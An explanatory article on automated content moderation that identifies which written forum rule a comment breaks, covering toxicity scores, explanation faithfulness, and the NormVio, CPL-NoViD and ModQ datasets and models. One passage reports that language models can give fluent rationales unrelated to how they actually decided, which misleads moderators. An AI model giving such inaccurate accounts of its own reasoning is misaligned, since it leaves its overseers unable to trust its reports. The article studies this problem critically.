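# Naming the Rule a Comment Breaks: Explanations in Automated Moderation and Their Use to Moderators and Users

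## What it means to name the rule behind a flag

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts and comments that may break an online platform's rules. The software flags a comment to signal that it may break a rule and that somebody should review, hide or remove it. If the system provides only a flag, the moderator has to work out which rule the comment may break. Some systems add a rule label, which is the system's estimate of the specific written rule the comment breaks. Rule identification is the task of choosing that rule from a community's whole list, or choosing "none". Most of the systems that researchers have studied handle text comments on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums, and similar sites. The results may not apply to images, video or other kinds of platform.

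### From a comment to a removal notice

A Reddit comment can reach moderators because another user reports it, Reddit's spam filter catches it, or AutoModerator matches its text against patterns the moderators have set. Comments from all three sources go into a single list called the moderation queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports a survey of 110 moderators about this queue. A moderator approves or removes each comment. If the moderator removes it, the commenter may receive a removal explanation, which is a message giving the grounds, and may appeal.

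The queue often shows too little information for a decision. More than 84 per cent of the respondents said they at least sometimes leave it to look for context, most often the conversation around the comment, but also the user's history or earlier decisions. The queue can also omit information about the rule. One moderator complained that users choose among several reasons when they report spam, but that the queue shows all of them as "spam".

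Reddit's moderators are unpaid volunteers who write the rules they enforce. Each forum, or subreddit, has its own list of rules, and each rule has a short title and a longer description. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) gives an example from the Minecraft subreddit. Its title is a request to keep self-promotion to a minimum, and its description adds that paid services are unwelcome and that new users face limits on outside links. On Facebook and TikTok, by contrast, contracted professionals apply one company policy across the whole platform, and large-scale automated flagging feeds them cases.

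This difference changes what a labelling system has to learn. A system built for a company can learn one list of policies, but on Reddit the rules vary by forum, so a label that is right in one forum may name a rule that doesn't exist in another. Moderators' knowledge of the rules also varies. A volunteer who helped write a rule may know the intent behind it, while a contractor has only the text and whatever training the company gives.

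### Five outputs for one comment

Take an invented forum for home bakers with three rules:

1. Be civil. Do not insult other members.
2. No self-promotion. Do not advertise your own shop, channel or blog.
3. No medical advice. Do not tell people what they can safely eat with an illness or allergy.

A member asks for bread recipes for a son with coeliac disease, an immune reaction to the gluten in wheat. Someone replies: "Ignore the doctors, those clowns know nothing. Sourdough is safe for coeliacs, give your son a slice." The reply breaks rule 3 but not rule 1, because rule 1 protects members and the insult is about doctors. A moderation system could attach any of the following to the reply.

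| Output | Invented example | What the moderator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 0.78 | The wording resembles text that people have called rude |
| Violation category | "Harmful advice" | The broad class of problem |
| Rule label | Rule 3, "No medical advice" | Which rule to check, and which to quote to the author |
| Highlighted span | "safe for coeliacs, give your son a slice" | Where in the comment to look |
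| Free-text explanation | "The comment tells a parent that a child with coeliac disease can eat sourdough, which is medical advice." | How the words connect to the rule |

A violation category groups many differently worded rules into one class, such as incivility or spam. This makes forums easier to compare but loses the wording of each forum's own rules. The category "harmful advice" would also cover a tip about lifting a hot pan with a wet cloth, which none of the three rules forbids.

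*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations and distinguishes three types: highlighted spans, free text, and structured explanations, which follow a template or a chain of set steps. A highlighted span can only contain words from the comment. Free text can also include outside facts, such as that ordinary sourdough contains gluten. This freedom also lets a language model, a program that generates text, write a reason that had no part in the decision.

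### Why a toxicity score cannot stand in for a rule label

The best-known source of toxicity scores is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably leave the conversation. The service also scores attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. It will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the idea of a general score for bad language will remain.

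Such a score takes no account of a forum's rules. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service, and they stress that the same text receives the same score whatever the setting. A higher score also doesn't mean a more severe offence. In the baking forum, a moderator who saw only 0.78 would probably look at "clowns" and wrongly apply rule 1. A polite version of the reply ("Sourdough is fine for coeliacs, I'm sure your son will love it") would presumably score close to zero, but it would break rule 3 just as clearly. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the score measures rudeness and not whether a comment breaks a rule about medicine.

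Most written rules on Reddit are about something other than rudeness. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) sampled 1,000 subreddits from late 2016 and found that 523 had rules. They sorted all 3,789 rules by hand into 24 types. Among the subreddits with rules, 45 per cent had one about the format of posts, 39 per cent about staying on topic and 37 per cent about links and outside content. Rules against harassment appeared in 24 per cent and against hate speech in 20 per cent.

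The 24 types overlap, since one rule can belong to several, and two of them, "restrictive" and "prescriptive", describe how a rule is phrased (don't do this, do this) rather than what it forbids. The types also leave out much of what a rule says. A subreddit for pictures of otters had the rule "Your post must contain otters", which the researchers classified as "prescriptive" and "off-topic". A moderator who received only those two labels would not learn that the post lacked an otter. Wording also varied between subreddits, with only 3 per cent of the rules appearing word for word in more than one.

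In *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023) used these types (25 by their count, plus a row for "Others" in their table) to check how much of a moderator's work existing software could cover. They collected 41 rules from the subreddits r/Atheism, r/Movies and r/AskHistorians. Simple pattern matching could enforce four of the rules, such as a ban on links to certain websites. Of the other 37, only seven concerned toxicity. The researchers searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models, for models that could enforce the remaining 30. They found a directly usable model for six rules, a model that would need changes for 13, and none for 11, including the r/AskHistorians ban on homework questions.

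Even the seven toxicity rules did not perfectly match toxicity detectors, and four of them required changes to the model. For example, the r/Atheism rule against harassment permits swearing, and r/Movies lets users quote offensive lines from films if they use quotation marks.

These figures count rules, not violations, as the paper acknowledges. A forum with 20 rules might make most of its removals under the one about civility, and a toxicity detector would then be more useful than the count suggests. The proportion would also differ elsewhere, because more than half of the 41 rules come from r/AskHistorians, which has 23, while the subreddits with rules in the 2016 sample averaged about seven. The argument does not depend on the proportion, because a score that doesn't take the rules into account cannot identify which one a comment broke, even if it is usually the civility rule.

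### Correct, faithful, helpful

Suppose the system attaches rule 3 and the free-text explanation in the table to the sourdough reply. We can ask whether the rule is correct, whether it is actually the reason the system flagged the reply, and whether it helps the reader. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether the named rule is correct depends on the comment and the rule list. Someone who knows the forum, usually a moderator, decides which rule the comment breaks, and the researcher compares that rule with the one the system named.

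The system's real reason is harder to identify. It may have learned to react to the word "doctors" because most training comments containing that word broke rule 3. It would then label the sourdough reply correctly but give the same label to "Ask your doctors first", which is harmless. The explanation about a child with coeliac disease would still read well. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its decision. The explanation in this example is plausible but unfaithful. The reverse also happens. A system might wrongly choose rule 1 because it reacted to "clowns", and highlight that word. Its explanation would then be faithful, and a moderator could spot the mistake at once.

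Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because they do not see how the system works. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and watching the output. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe two such checks for a highlighted span. The span is sufficient if the system reaches the same decision from the highlighted words alone, and comprehensive if the system no longer reaches that decision without them. If the system stopped naming rule 3 when somebody deleted "doctors" but still named it when they deleted the advice about sourdough, the highlight on the advice would not be comprehensive. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the system, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

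Whether an explanation helps depends on how it affects the people who use it. A correct label may save no time if the violation was already obvious. An unfaithful explanation may help a great deal. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case in which a program highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works. If moderators do better with explanations in an experiment, that is therefore evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

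### Precision, recall and macro F1

Researchers mostly report correctness in three numbers. In a hypothetical test on 100 comments from the baking forum, ten break rule 1, ten break rule 3 and 80 break no rule. None of the comments breaks the rule on self-promotion.

| What the comments really are | System picks rule 1 | System picks rule 3 | System picks "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 break rule 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
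| 10 break rule 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 80 break no rule | 4 | 0 | 76 |

Precision is how often the system is right when it picks a given rule. It picks rule 1 for 16 comments and is right for eight of them, so its precision is 0.5. Recall is the share of comments breaking a rule for which the system picks that rule. Ten comments break rule 1, and the system picks it for eight of them, so its recall is 0.8. For rule 3, all four picks are right, so precision is 1.0, but recall is only 0.4.

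The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.62 for rule 1, 0.57 for rule 3 and 0.95 for "none". Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, here 0.71, so a rare rule counts as much as the large class of harmless comments. This matters because most comments break no rule. A system that labeled every comment "none" would be correct on 80 of the 100 comments but have a macro F1 of 0.30.

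The table also shows how much harder labelling is than flagging. The system flags 16 of the 20 violating comments but chooses the right rule for only 12 of those 16. Its recall is therefore 0.8 for flagging and 0.6 for labelling.

For moderators, low precision means extra work and low recall means missed violations. Cao and colleagues ran one of the Hugging Face models, a detector of sexual content, on examples that a moderator had collected for r/AskHistorians. On the rule about sensitive content, its recall was 92 per cent and its precision 57 per cent, so it missed few violations, but more than two in five of its flags were wrong. The researchers also showed 11 of the subreddit's moderators the scores of GPT-4 and Llama-2, two language models that are now several generations old, and asked what performance they would accept. In most cases the moderators would use a tool with precision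 and recall above 70 per cent, but they disagreed considerably about individual rules. One moderator said that complex rules would also need an explanation from the model, which is direct evidence of demand for explanations, though from only one person on an unusually demanding forum.

### The benefits that advocates expect

In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) review the use of language models at every stage of moderation, from labelling training data through detection, review and appeals to auditing. They write that the main purpose of generating explanations is to help human moderators make "faster, more accurate, and more consistent judgments". They also say that users will feel fairly treated only if the system gives its reasons.

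These are four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Testing speed means timing moderators with and without the explanation. Testing accuracy requires a trusted set of decisions to compare against, and testing consistency requires several moderators to judge the same comments independently. Only users can report whether a removal felt fair. The review offers little such evidence. The randomised trials it cites when discussing support for human moderators come from academic peer review, where automated feedback led reviewers to write more specific comments. Revising a report on a paper is quite different from working through a queue of 150 comments as a volunteer moderator.

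Kath and colleagues also report that language models can produce convincing rationales that have little to do with how they reached a decision, and that fluent text can lead moderators to accept wrong explanations as logical. In that case, an explanation could bring some of the four benefits without the others. If two moderators trusted a mistaken "Be civil" label on the sourdough reply, they would decide quickly and agree with each other. The reply's author would learn to stop calling doctors clowns but could go on telling parents that sourdough is safe.

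## Learning the broken rule from moderators' past decisions: NormVio and ModQ

A system needs examples of comments and the rules they broke to choose between "Be civil" and "No medical advice" for the sourdough reply. Moderators create such examples whenever they remove a comment and give the reason. Researchers have built two large datasets from these decisions, one from Reddit and one from Lemmy, a smaller network of forums that publishes its moderation records. The models they trained on this data are tiny by 2026 standards, and the results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest. How they collected the labels still matters, because a system trained on moderators' stated reasons can learn only from the removals that moderators explained.

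### NormVio: removals with a publicly cited rule

Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues built the Reddit dataset, NormVio, for *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021). They collected the 500 most recent comments of each moderator in the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers. From these they kept the replies to removed comments in which the moderator cited a rule by number ("this comment violates Rule 2") or repeated a rule's exact text. The rule in each reply serves as the label for the removed comment.

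Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so the researchers looked for the originals in Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments. They found 20,137 but couldn't find another 20,727. The archive probably missed many comments that moderators removed within moments, so NormVio may contain too few of the violations that moderators catch fastest. For examples of acceptable comments, the researchers added 31,875 conversations in which the last comment had stayed up. They matched each removed comment with up to two of these conversations, chosen from the same post and similar in length, so that a model can't succeed by learning which topics lead to removals. Some of the comments that stayed up may still break a rule, since moderators miss some violations.

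The dataset covers 24,916 rules, far too many to learn one by one from 20,000 removals. To group them, Park and colleagues used the 3,789 rules that Fiesler and colleagues had sorted by hand to train a separate classifier, a program that assigns text to a class, for each of 21 types of rule. They left out the two types that describe phrasing and one that covered more than 90 per cent of rules. The classifiers' macro F1 averaged 0.75, ranging from 0.96 for rules about trolling to 0.46 for rules about low-quality content and 0.43 for "personal army" rules. The researchers then merged the 21 types into nine violation categories: incivility, harassment, hate speech, trolling, spam, format, content, off-topic and meta-rules. Meta-rules concern the running of the forum, such as a ban on downvoting. Each violation category in NormVio therefore depends both on the rule label, which comes directly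 from a moderator, and on a classifier that sometimes assigns the rule to the wrong type.

In NormVio, 55 per cent of the removed comments broke rules against incivility or hate speech, although rules about format and content were common in the rule lists. When Park and colleagues ran Perspective API, a toxicity detector, on their test comments, it still missed 42 per cent of all violations, even with a threshold tuned for each category.

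### What the forum and the conversation add

Park and colleagues built two kinds of model. The first predicts the category of violation using nine classifiers, one for each category. The classifiers are based on BERT, a 2018 language model that analyses text but does not write it. The researchers tested them on the comment alone, with the conversation before it, with the name of the subreddit, or with both. The best version had an F1 of 0.79, roughly 50 per cent higher than that of methods that ignored context.

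Adding the subreddit's name to the input helped in every category. In incivility, it raised the F1 by 0.08. An example from r/classicwow, a forum about the game World of Warcraft, suggests why. A user called someone a "stupid idiot", and the classifier given only the comment labelled it as harassment. Park and colleagues counted none of the forum's eight rules as a harassment rule, and the moderators cite the civility rule in such cases. A model given the name "classicwow" can learn this from earlier removals. Adding the name corrected 154 false alarms for harassment, and 106 of those comments had broken a civility rule.

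Including the earlier conversation had a less consistent effect. It helped most with format rules. In one case, a comment said only that its author had found something and gave a link, which could break a rule about links or one about spam. The same user had asked in the previous message where to buy the product, so they were answering their own question with a link to a shop. Models given the conversation tended to do worse on rare categories such as trolling and meta-rules, perhaps because the extra component that processed it had too few examples to learn from.

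The second kind of model comes closer to rule identification. It takes a comment and the full text of one rule, and predicts whether the comment breaks that rule. One model can then serve every forum, including forums whose rules it has never seen. Park and colleagues trained it on three kinds of pair:

- a removed comment with the rule the moderator cited, as a "yes";
- an acceptable comment from the same discussion with that rule, as a "no";
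- a removed comment with another rule from the same subreddit, chosen at random, as a "no".

The third kind matters most for labelling. Without it, the model could learn to recognise bad comments and ignore the rule. In the baking forum, the training data would label the sourdough reply "yes" when paired with "No medical advice" and "no" when paired with "No self-promotion". But when two rules overlap, the comment may also break the randomly chosen rule, and the model then learns from a wrong "no".

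For the test, Park and colleagues paired each comment with every rule of its subreddit. The rule-text model therefore had to reject many more pairs, so its scores are hard to compare with those of the other kind of model. Context made less difference to the rule-text model, possibly because the wording of the rule already settled some ambiguous cases.

### CPL-NoViD: one question about one rule

In *CPL-NoViD*, He, May and Lerman (2024) trained a version of Google's T5 to answer a question in ordinary English about whether a comment violates a rule. The question includes the subreddit's name, the text of the rule and up to six comments from the conversation, ending with the one to be judged. The model compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer. T5 had already been trained to fill gaps in text, so He and colleagues expected it to need fewer labelled examples than a classifier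 with new parts to train.

On NormVio, CPL-NoViD had an average F1 of 0.782 over the nine categories, against 0.765 for the older design with BERT. The older design scored 0.778 with T5 in place of BERT, so most of the gain came from the newer language model. The remaining difference of 0.004 is smaller than the variation between training runs. A baseline that always gave the more common answer scored 0.626.

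CPL-NoViD did not learn well from few examples. With 50 training examples per category, it scored 0.599, better than the older design but worse than always giving the more common answer. The scores reported for 100 examples are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the full-data scores in every category for both models.

Giving CPL-NoViD up to five earlier comments raised its F1 from 0.731 to 0.786 for off-topic comments and from 0.790 to 0.822 for spam. Its F1 for incivility stayed at about 0.80, since an insult is usually recognisable on its own.

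These scores do not show that CPL-NoViD can identify the broken rule. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025), in *Asking For It*, examined its evaluation code and found that the code tests the model on only one rule for each comment, the one already linked to that comment in the data. If a moderator removed a comment for a personal attack, the code tests whether the model says the comment breaks the rule against personal attacks. It doesn't test whether the model would also answer "yes" for hate speech, or for every other rule on the list.

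In the baking forum, the model would be given the sourdough reply and rule 3, and the correct answer would be "yes", the reply breaks the rule. Each acceptable comment comes with the same rule as the removed comment it matches, so a model could do well by ignoring the rule and only guessing which comments moderators had removed. A moderator with a new comment does not know which rule to ask about.

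### Lemmy's public record

Samory and colleagues built ModQ to choose from the whole list of rules at once. They published the final version of the paper in May 2026 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. They trained and tested ModQ on NormVio and on a new dataset from Lemmy. Lemmy resembles Reddit, but it consists of many independently run servers, and anyone can download the log of moderators' actions. A log entry can include the moderator's reason, even if the moderator never replied to the comment in public.

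The researchers kept English comments whose text was still available and whose removal came with a reason. They excluded mass removals and comments that moderators later restored. This left 19,016 removed comments, and they added 21,518 that had stayed up in the same 413 communities.

To turn these entries into rule labels, the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract each community's rules from its self-description, where Lemmy communities usually publish them mixed with other text. They checked 100 of the extracted rule lists by hand and measured an accuracy of 86.9 per cent. They used the description in force when the moderator removed the comment, because a rule inserted later may turn the old "Rule 6" into "Rule 7".

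They then matched each reason to a rule. In the final dataset, 80 per cent of the reasons cite a rule number, which a simple text pattern can find. For the other 20 per cent, the researchers converted the reason and each rule into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They accepted a match if the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.85. "Giving medical advice" would probably match "No medical advice", while "dangerous nonsense" probably would not match any rule. The researchers chose the threshold by judgement, but they checked 50 of these matches and found no errors. A high threshold avoids wrong labels but loses removals with unusually worded reasons.

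### Two ways to choose from a list

ModQ treats rule identification as a reading comprehension task, in which the comment is the question and the rule list contains the answer. Both versions of ModQ are based on BERT.

ModQ-Extract receives the comment and all the rules joined into one text. For each position in that text, it estimates how likely the answer is to start or end there. In the usual form of this method, the model picks the start i and the end j, with i no later than j, that maximize P_start(i) × P_end(j). The selected words identify the rule, and if they span more than one, ModQ chooses the rule they cover most fully. In the baking forum, the model might select "what they can safely eat with an illness", which lies inside rule 3. Unlike a highlighted span in the comment, these words come from the rule, so they do not show the moderator where in the comment the problem is.

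A model trained this way could learn shortcuts. If the first rule is usually about civility, for example, it could choose that rule for every insult, regardless of the rule's text. The researchers therefore shuffled and renumbered the rules during training. They also left out one rule at random, sometimes the correct one, so that the model would not memorise a community's list.

ModQ-Select gives each rule a separate score for how well it fits the comment, and takes the highest:

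chosen rule = argmax over k of s(c, r_k)

Here c is the comment plus the community's name, r_k is the text of rule k, and s is the score. "Argmax" picks the k with the highest score. During training, the model receives the comment with each rule in turn and learns to score the cited rule high and the others low.

Suppose the baking forum adds a fourth rule: "Be kind to beginners. Do not mock anyone's bread." A beginner then posts a photo of a flat loaf, and someone replies: "That loaf is a disgrace. Stick to shop bread." A moderator removes the reply under rule 4. The scores below are invented, and option 0 means "no rule broken".

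| Option | Sourdough reply | "That loaf is a disgrace" |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No rule broken | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1. Be civil | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 2. No self-promotion | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3. No medical advice | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 4. Be kind to beginners | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| **Rule chosen** | **3** | **1** |
| **Rule the moderator cited** | **3** | **4** |

ModQ-Select would label the sourdough reply correctly and the comment about the loaf incorrectly. The CPL-NoViD test would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have covered only rule 4, and a model that answers "yes" above 0.5 would have passed with a score of 0.64.

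The system takes the rule list as an input, so it could keep working without retraining if the forum deleted rule 3. But it would then wrongly choose rule 1 for the sourdough reply, because rule 1 has the highest remaining score, 0.48.

The models' small size matters to volunteers who pay for their own computing. Training ModQ-Select on an RTX 3060, a graphics card sold for home computers, took five passes through the data, each lasting an hour.

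### What the scores count

Both versions of ModQ choose an exact rule, but the published scores do not measure how often it is the correct one. NormVio's classifiers predict only violation categories, so Samory and colleagues converted every chosen rule and every cited rule into those categories to compare the systems. In the example, "Be civil" and "Be kind to beginners" would both fall under incivility, so the comment about the loaf would count as a success even though the chosen rule is wrong.

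Macro F1 is also calculated differently here than in the previous section's worked example, which averaged over rules. Here each category is a separate yes-or-no question, and macro F1 averages the F1 for "in this category" and the F1 for "not in this category". When a category is rare, nearly every comment falls outside it, so a system can score about 0.5 without finding any violations.

Macro F1 on Lemmy:

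| Category | Naive Bayes | NormVio | CPL-NoViD | ModQ-Extract | ModQ-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spam | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Content | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Doxxing | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Format | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
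| Meta-rules | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Off-topic | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Trolling | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Other | 0.71 | – | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Safe | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Macro F1 on Reddit:

| Category | Naive Bayes | NormVio | CPL-NoViD | ModQ-Extract | ModQ-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
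| Hate speech | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Spam | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Content | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Doxxing | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Format | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Meta-rules | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Off-topic | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Trolling | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
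| Safe | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Doxxing means publishing someone's private information, and "safe" means the comment broke no rule. Naive Bayes is a simple method that uses only the words in the comment, with a separate model for each community. "NormVio" here means Park and colleagues' category classifiers given the comment and the community's name as input.

ModQ-Select scores best or ties for best in 11 of the 12 categories on Lemmy and in six of the 11 on Reddit. On Lemmy its lead over NormVio is at most 0.04, even though NormVio's classifiers are never given the rules. Once a model has been trained on many removals from a community, the text of the rules seems to add little to its category score. The lead on Reddit is larger, up to 0.10 for doxxing. Naive Bayes also does quite well on Lemmy, so a comment's words alone are often enough to identify its category there.

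CPL-NoViD's results on Reddit support the criticism of its original test. Samory and colleagues tested it against every rule in the community, and its scores for spam, format and meta-rules fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, close to the 0.49 from random guessing. They also left out the earlier conversation, which put CPL-NoViD at a disadvantage. But this omission lowered the spam score by only about 0.03 in He and colleagues' own test, and it does not explain why CPL-NoViD did so much better on Lemmy.

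Several features of the data make the scores higher than a moderator would see in practice. Samory and colleagues could not retrieve the complete rule lists for Reddit, so they rebuilt each list from the rules that appear in NormVio. This left an average of three rules to choose from, while Park and colleagues had counted 7.7 per community. On Lemmy the average was six.

The categories on Lemmy also overlap heavily. A removed comment there falls into an average of 2.7 of the 11 violation categories, compared with 1.1 on Reddit. About 80 per cent of the removed comments on Lemmy fall under meta-rules, so a system could do well in that category by assigning it to every comment it flags. The classifiers that assign these categories were trained on Reddit's rules and may work less well on Lemmy's.

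The Reddit and Lemmy tables may average scores differently. Random guessing scores 0.49 in every violation category on Reddit, which is expected if the large "not in this category" class counts for half the score. On Lemmy it scores only 0.10 for spam and off-topic, which is hardly possible under the same formula. It is therefore safer to compare systems within a table than to compare Lemmy with Reddit.

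Both datasets also contain a far higher share of violations than is normal on a forum. Moderators had removed 47 per cent of the comments in the Lemmy dataset and 39 per cent in the Reddit one. In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) followed 56 subreddits for about three weeks and found that moderators removed less than 2 per cent of English comments.

The share of comments that break a rule has a large effect on precision. Suppose a system catches 85 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 12 per cent of harmless comments. If 47 per cent of comments are violations, about 86 per cent of its flags are correct. If 2 per cent are violations, only about 13 per cent of its flags are correct, and most of the rule labels a moderator sees are on comments that broke no rule. The problem would be smaller in a moderation queue, where users' reports have already filtered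 the comments.

### New rules, new forums and common mistakes

Before training ModQ, Samory and colleagues set aside all the data from 20 randomly chosen communities and, separately, all the data for 20 rules, to simulate a new forum and a newly written rule. On Lemmy, every system did worse on the unseen communities and rules than on familiar ones. Both versions of ModQ still outperformed NormVio and CPL-NoViD in nearly all categories, and the gap was wider for unseen rules. This is consistent with ModQ's design, since a model that takes the rule as an input can use it even when the rule is new. But 20 rules are a small sample of the thousands that forums have written.

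Earlier experiments by He and colleagues suggest how much the kind of rule matters. They removed one category at a time from CPL-NoViD's training data and tested the model on that category. F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.62 for content rules, which cover low-quality posts and spoilers, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for spam. It hardly changed for hate speech (0.79 to 0.78). A model can probably recognise hate speech from what it has learned elsewhere, while "low quality" means something different in each forum. These results have the same weakness as the original test, because the model had to consider only one rule for each comment.

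ModQ-Select's most common mistake is to label a violation as safe, especially when the comment broke a rule on civility, content or format, or a meta-rule. A moderator who uses it would get fewer false flags but would have to find more violations without help. Samory and colleagues consider this caution desirable when a human makes the final decision.

It also confuses similar categories, often taking format violations for content violations and meta-rule violations for incivility. The researchers call such errors "semantically reasonable", and they may do little harm when a moderator only wants to know whether to remove a comment. They matter more when the label goes to the user. For example, "Mark spoilers" is a content rule and "Tag all posts" is a format rule, so a user who broke one but is shown the other will correct the wrong thing.

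We don't know how often ModQ chooses the exact rule. A later benchmark, PluRule, measures this for general language models. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used PluRule to test another way of learning from past decisions. For each new comment, they found the five most similar past comments from the same subreddit and gave the model all six, along with the moderators' decisions on the past ones, rather than training it on a forum's removals. One of their two models, Jev, generally chose the exact rule more often with these precedents than with the written rules alone. The other, Laya, did not benefit consistently.

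### The removals nobody explained

NormVio contains only removals that a moderator explained in public by citing a rule, and these are not a random sample of all removals. Many moderators send the user a private message instead (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, 2023). In r/changemyview, a forum for debating opinions, the moderator usually replies to the removed comment (*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, 2019). A forum like that can supply many examples, while an equally strict forum whose moderators use private messages supplies none. A model trained on NormVio therefore learns mostly from forums where moderators explain removals in public.

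Private records suggest that a large share of removals is missing. In *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) obtained moderators' logs from 126 subreddits. Human moderators removed 1,477 comments a day in total, but marked only 450 posts or comments a day with the badge that shows a moderator is speaking officially. Even if all 450 had explained comment removals, they would have covered less than a third of them. This is only a rough indication, because moderators can also reply without the badge.

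The missing removals may also involve different rules. A moderator might explain a rule about post format to a newcomer who could learn from it, but delete an advertisement without comment. Park and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing public explanations that cite a rule with public explanations where they had to infer it, and found almost the same mix of violation types. This suggests that searching for rule numbers and quoted rules did not skew the mix much, but the comparison left out removals that moderators explained in private or not at all.

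Lemmy's logs reduce this bias because they record removals whether or not the moderator replied in public. But ModQ's dataset still leaves out every removal without a reason, and every reason that did not match a written rule. That loss can be large. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ModQ, collected five years of logs from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. Of 3.7 million comments, only 594,000, or 16 per cent, had an interpretable reason. Most of these subreddits deal with politics or other controversial subjects, so the share may differ elsewhere.

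Some removals match no written rule, because moderators also apply unwritten criteria. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found, for instance, that 16 per cent of the subreddits in its data had removed more than 90 per cent of the comments that mentioned "mod".

Excluding restored comments also makes ModQ's task easier. Alipour and colleagues found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment. Trolling and doxxing were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, and language models agreed less often with the moderators' final decision on them. ModQ's filter removes comments that one moderator deleted and another restored, where a second opinion might have been most useful. The filter may partly explain ModQ's high scores for trolling and doxxing on Lemmy.

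Another way around the bias is to have people label removed comments afterwards, whether or not a moderator explained the removal. Ye and colleagues had three annotators read 145 removed comments from a subreddit about stocks and choose the rule each one broke. The researchers dropped one rule with too few examples and the comments marked "not sure", and kept the comments on which the annotators agreed most. This left 111 comments, of which 54 lacked context, 36 were uncivil and 21 were spam or self-promotion.

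A simple classifier then chose among the three rules. Its F1 was 0.81 for uncivil comments, 0.77 for missing context and 0.62 for spam. The task was much easier than a moderator's because every comment had broken a rule and the doubtful ones had been removed.

The labels also record what an outsider thinks a comment did wrong, which may differ from the moderator's reason. In the same study, Ye and colleagues found a removed comment from r/halo, a forum about a video game, whose author was disappointed with a Halo console. They could only guess that the moderators had removed it for criticizing the product.

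## How often a general model picks the right rule: the PluRule benchmark

A forum without a long record of explained removals cannot train a model like ModQ. Its moderators could instead give a general language model the forum's rules and ask which one a comment breaks. Researchers first tested this with GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, and those scores are now mainly of historical interest.

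In *LLM-Mod* (2024), Kolla and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 744 posts from nine subreddits. It approved 92.3 per cent of the 600 acceptable posts but flagged only 43.1 per cent of the 144 that broke a rule. Reddit does not provide removed posts, so the researchers wrote 47 of the violating posts themselves and produced another 61 with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 did well when specific words signalled a violation, such as "what if" in a forum that bans hypothetical questions, but badly when it had to work out an author's position. When the researchers asked how confident it was, it often reversed its decision.

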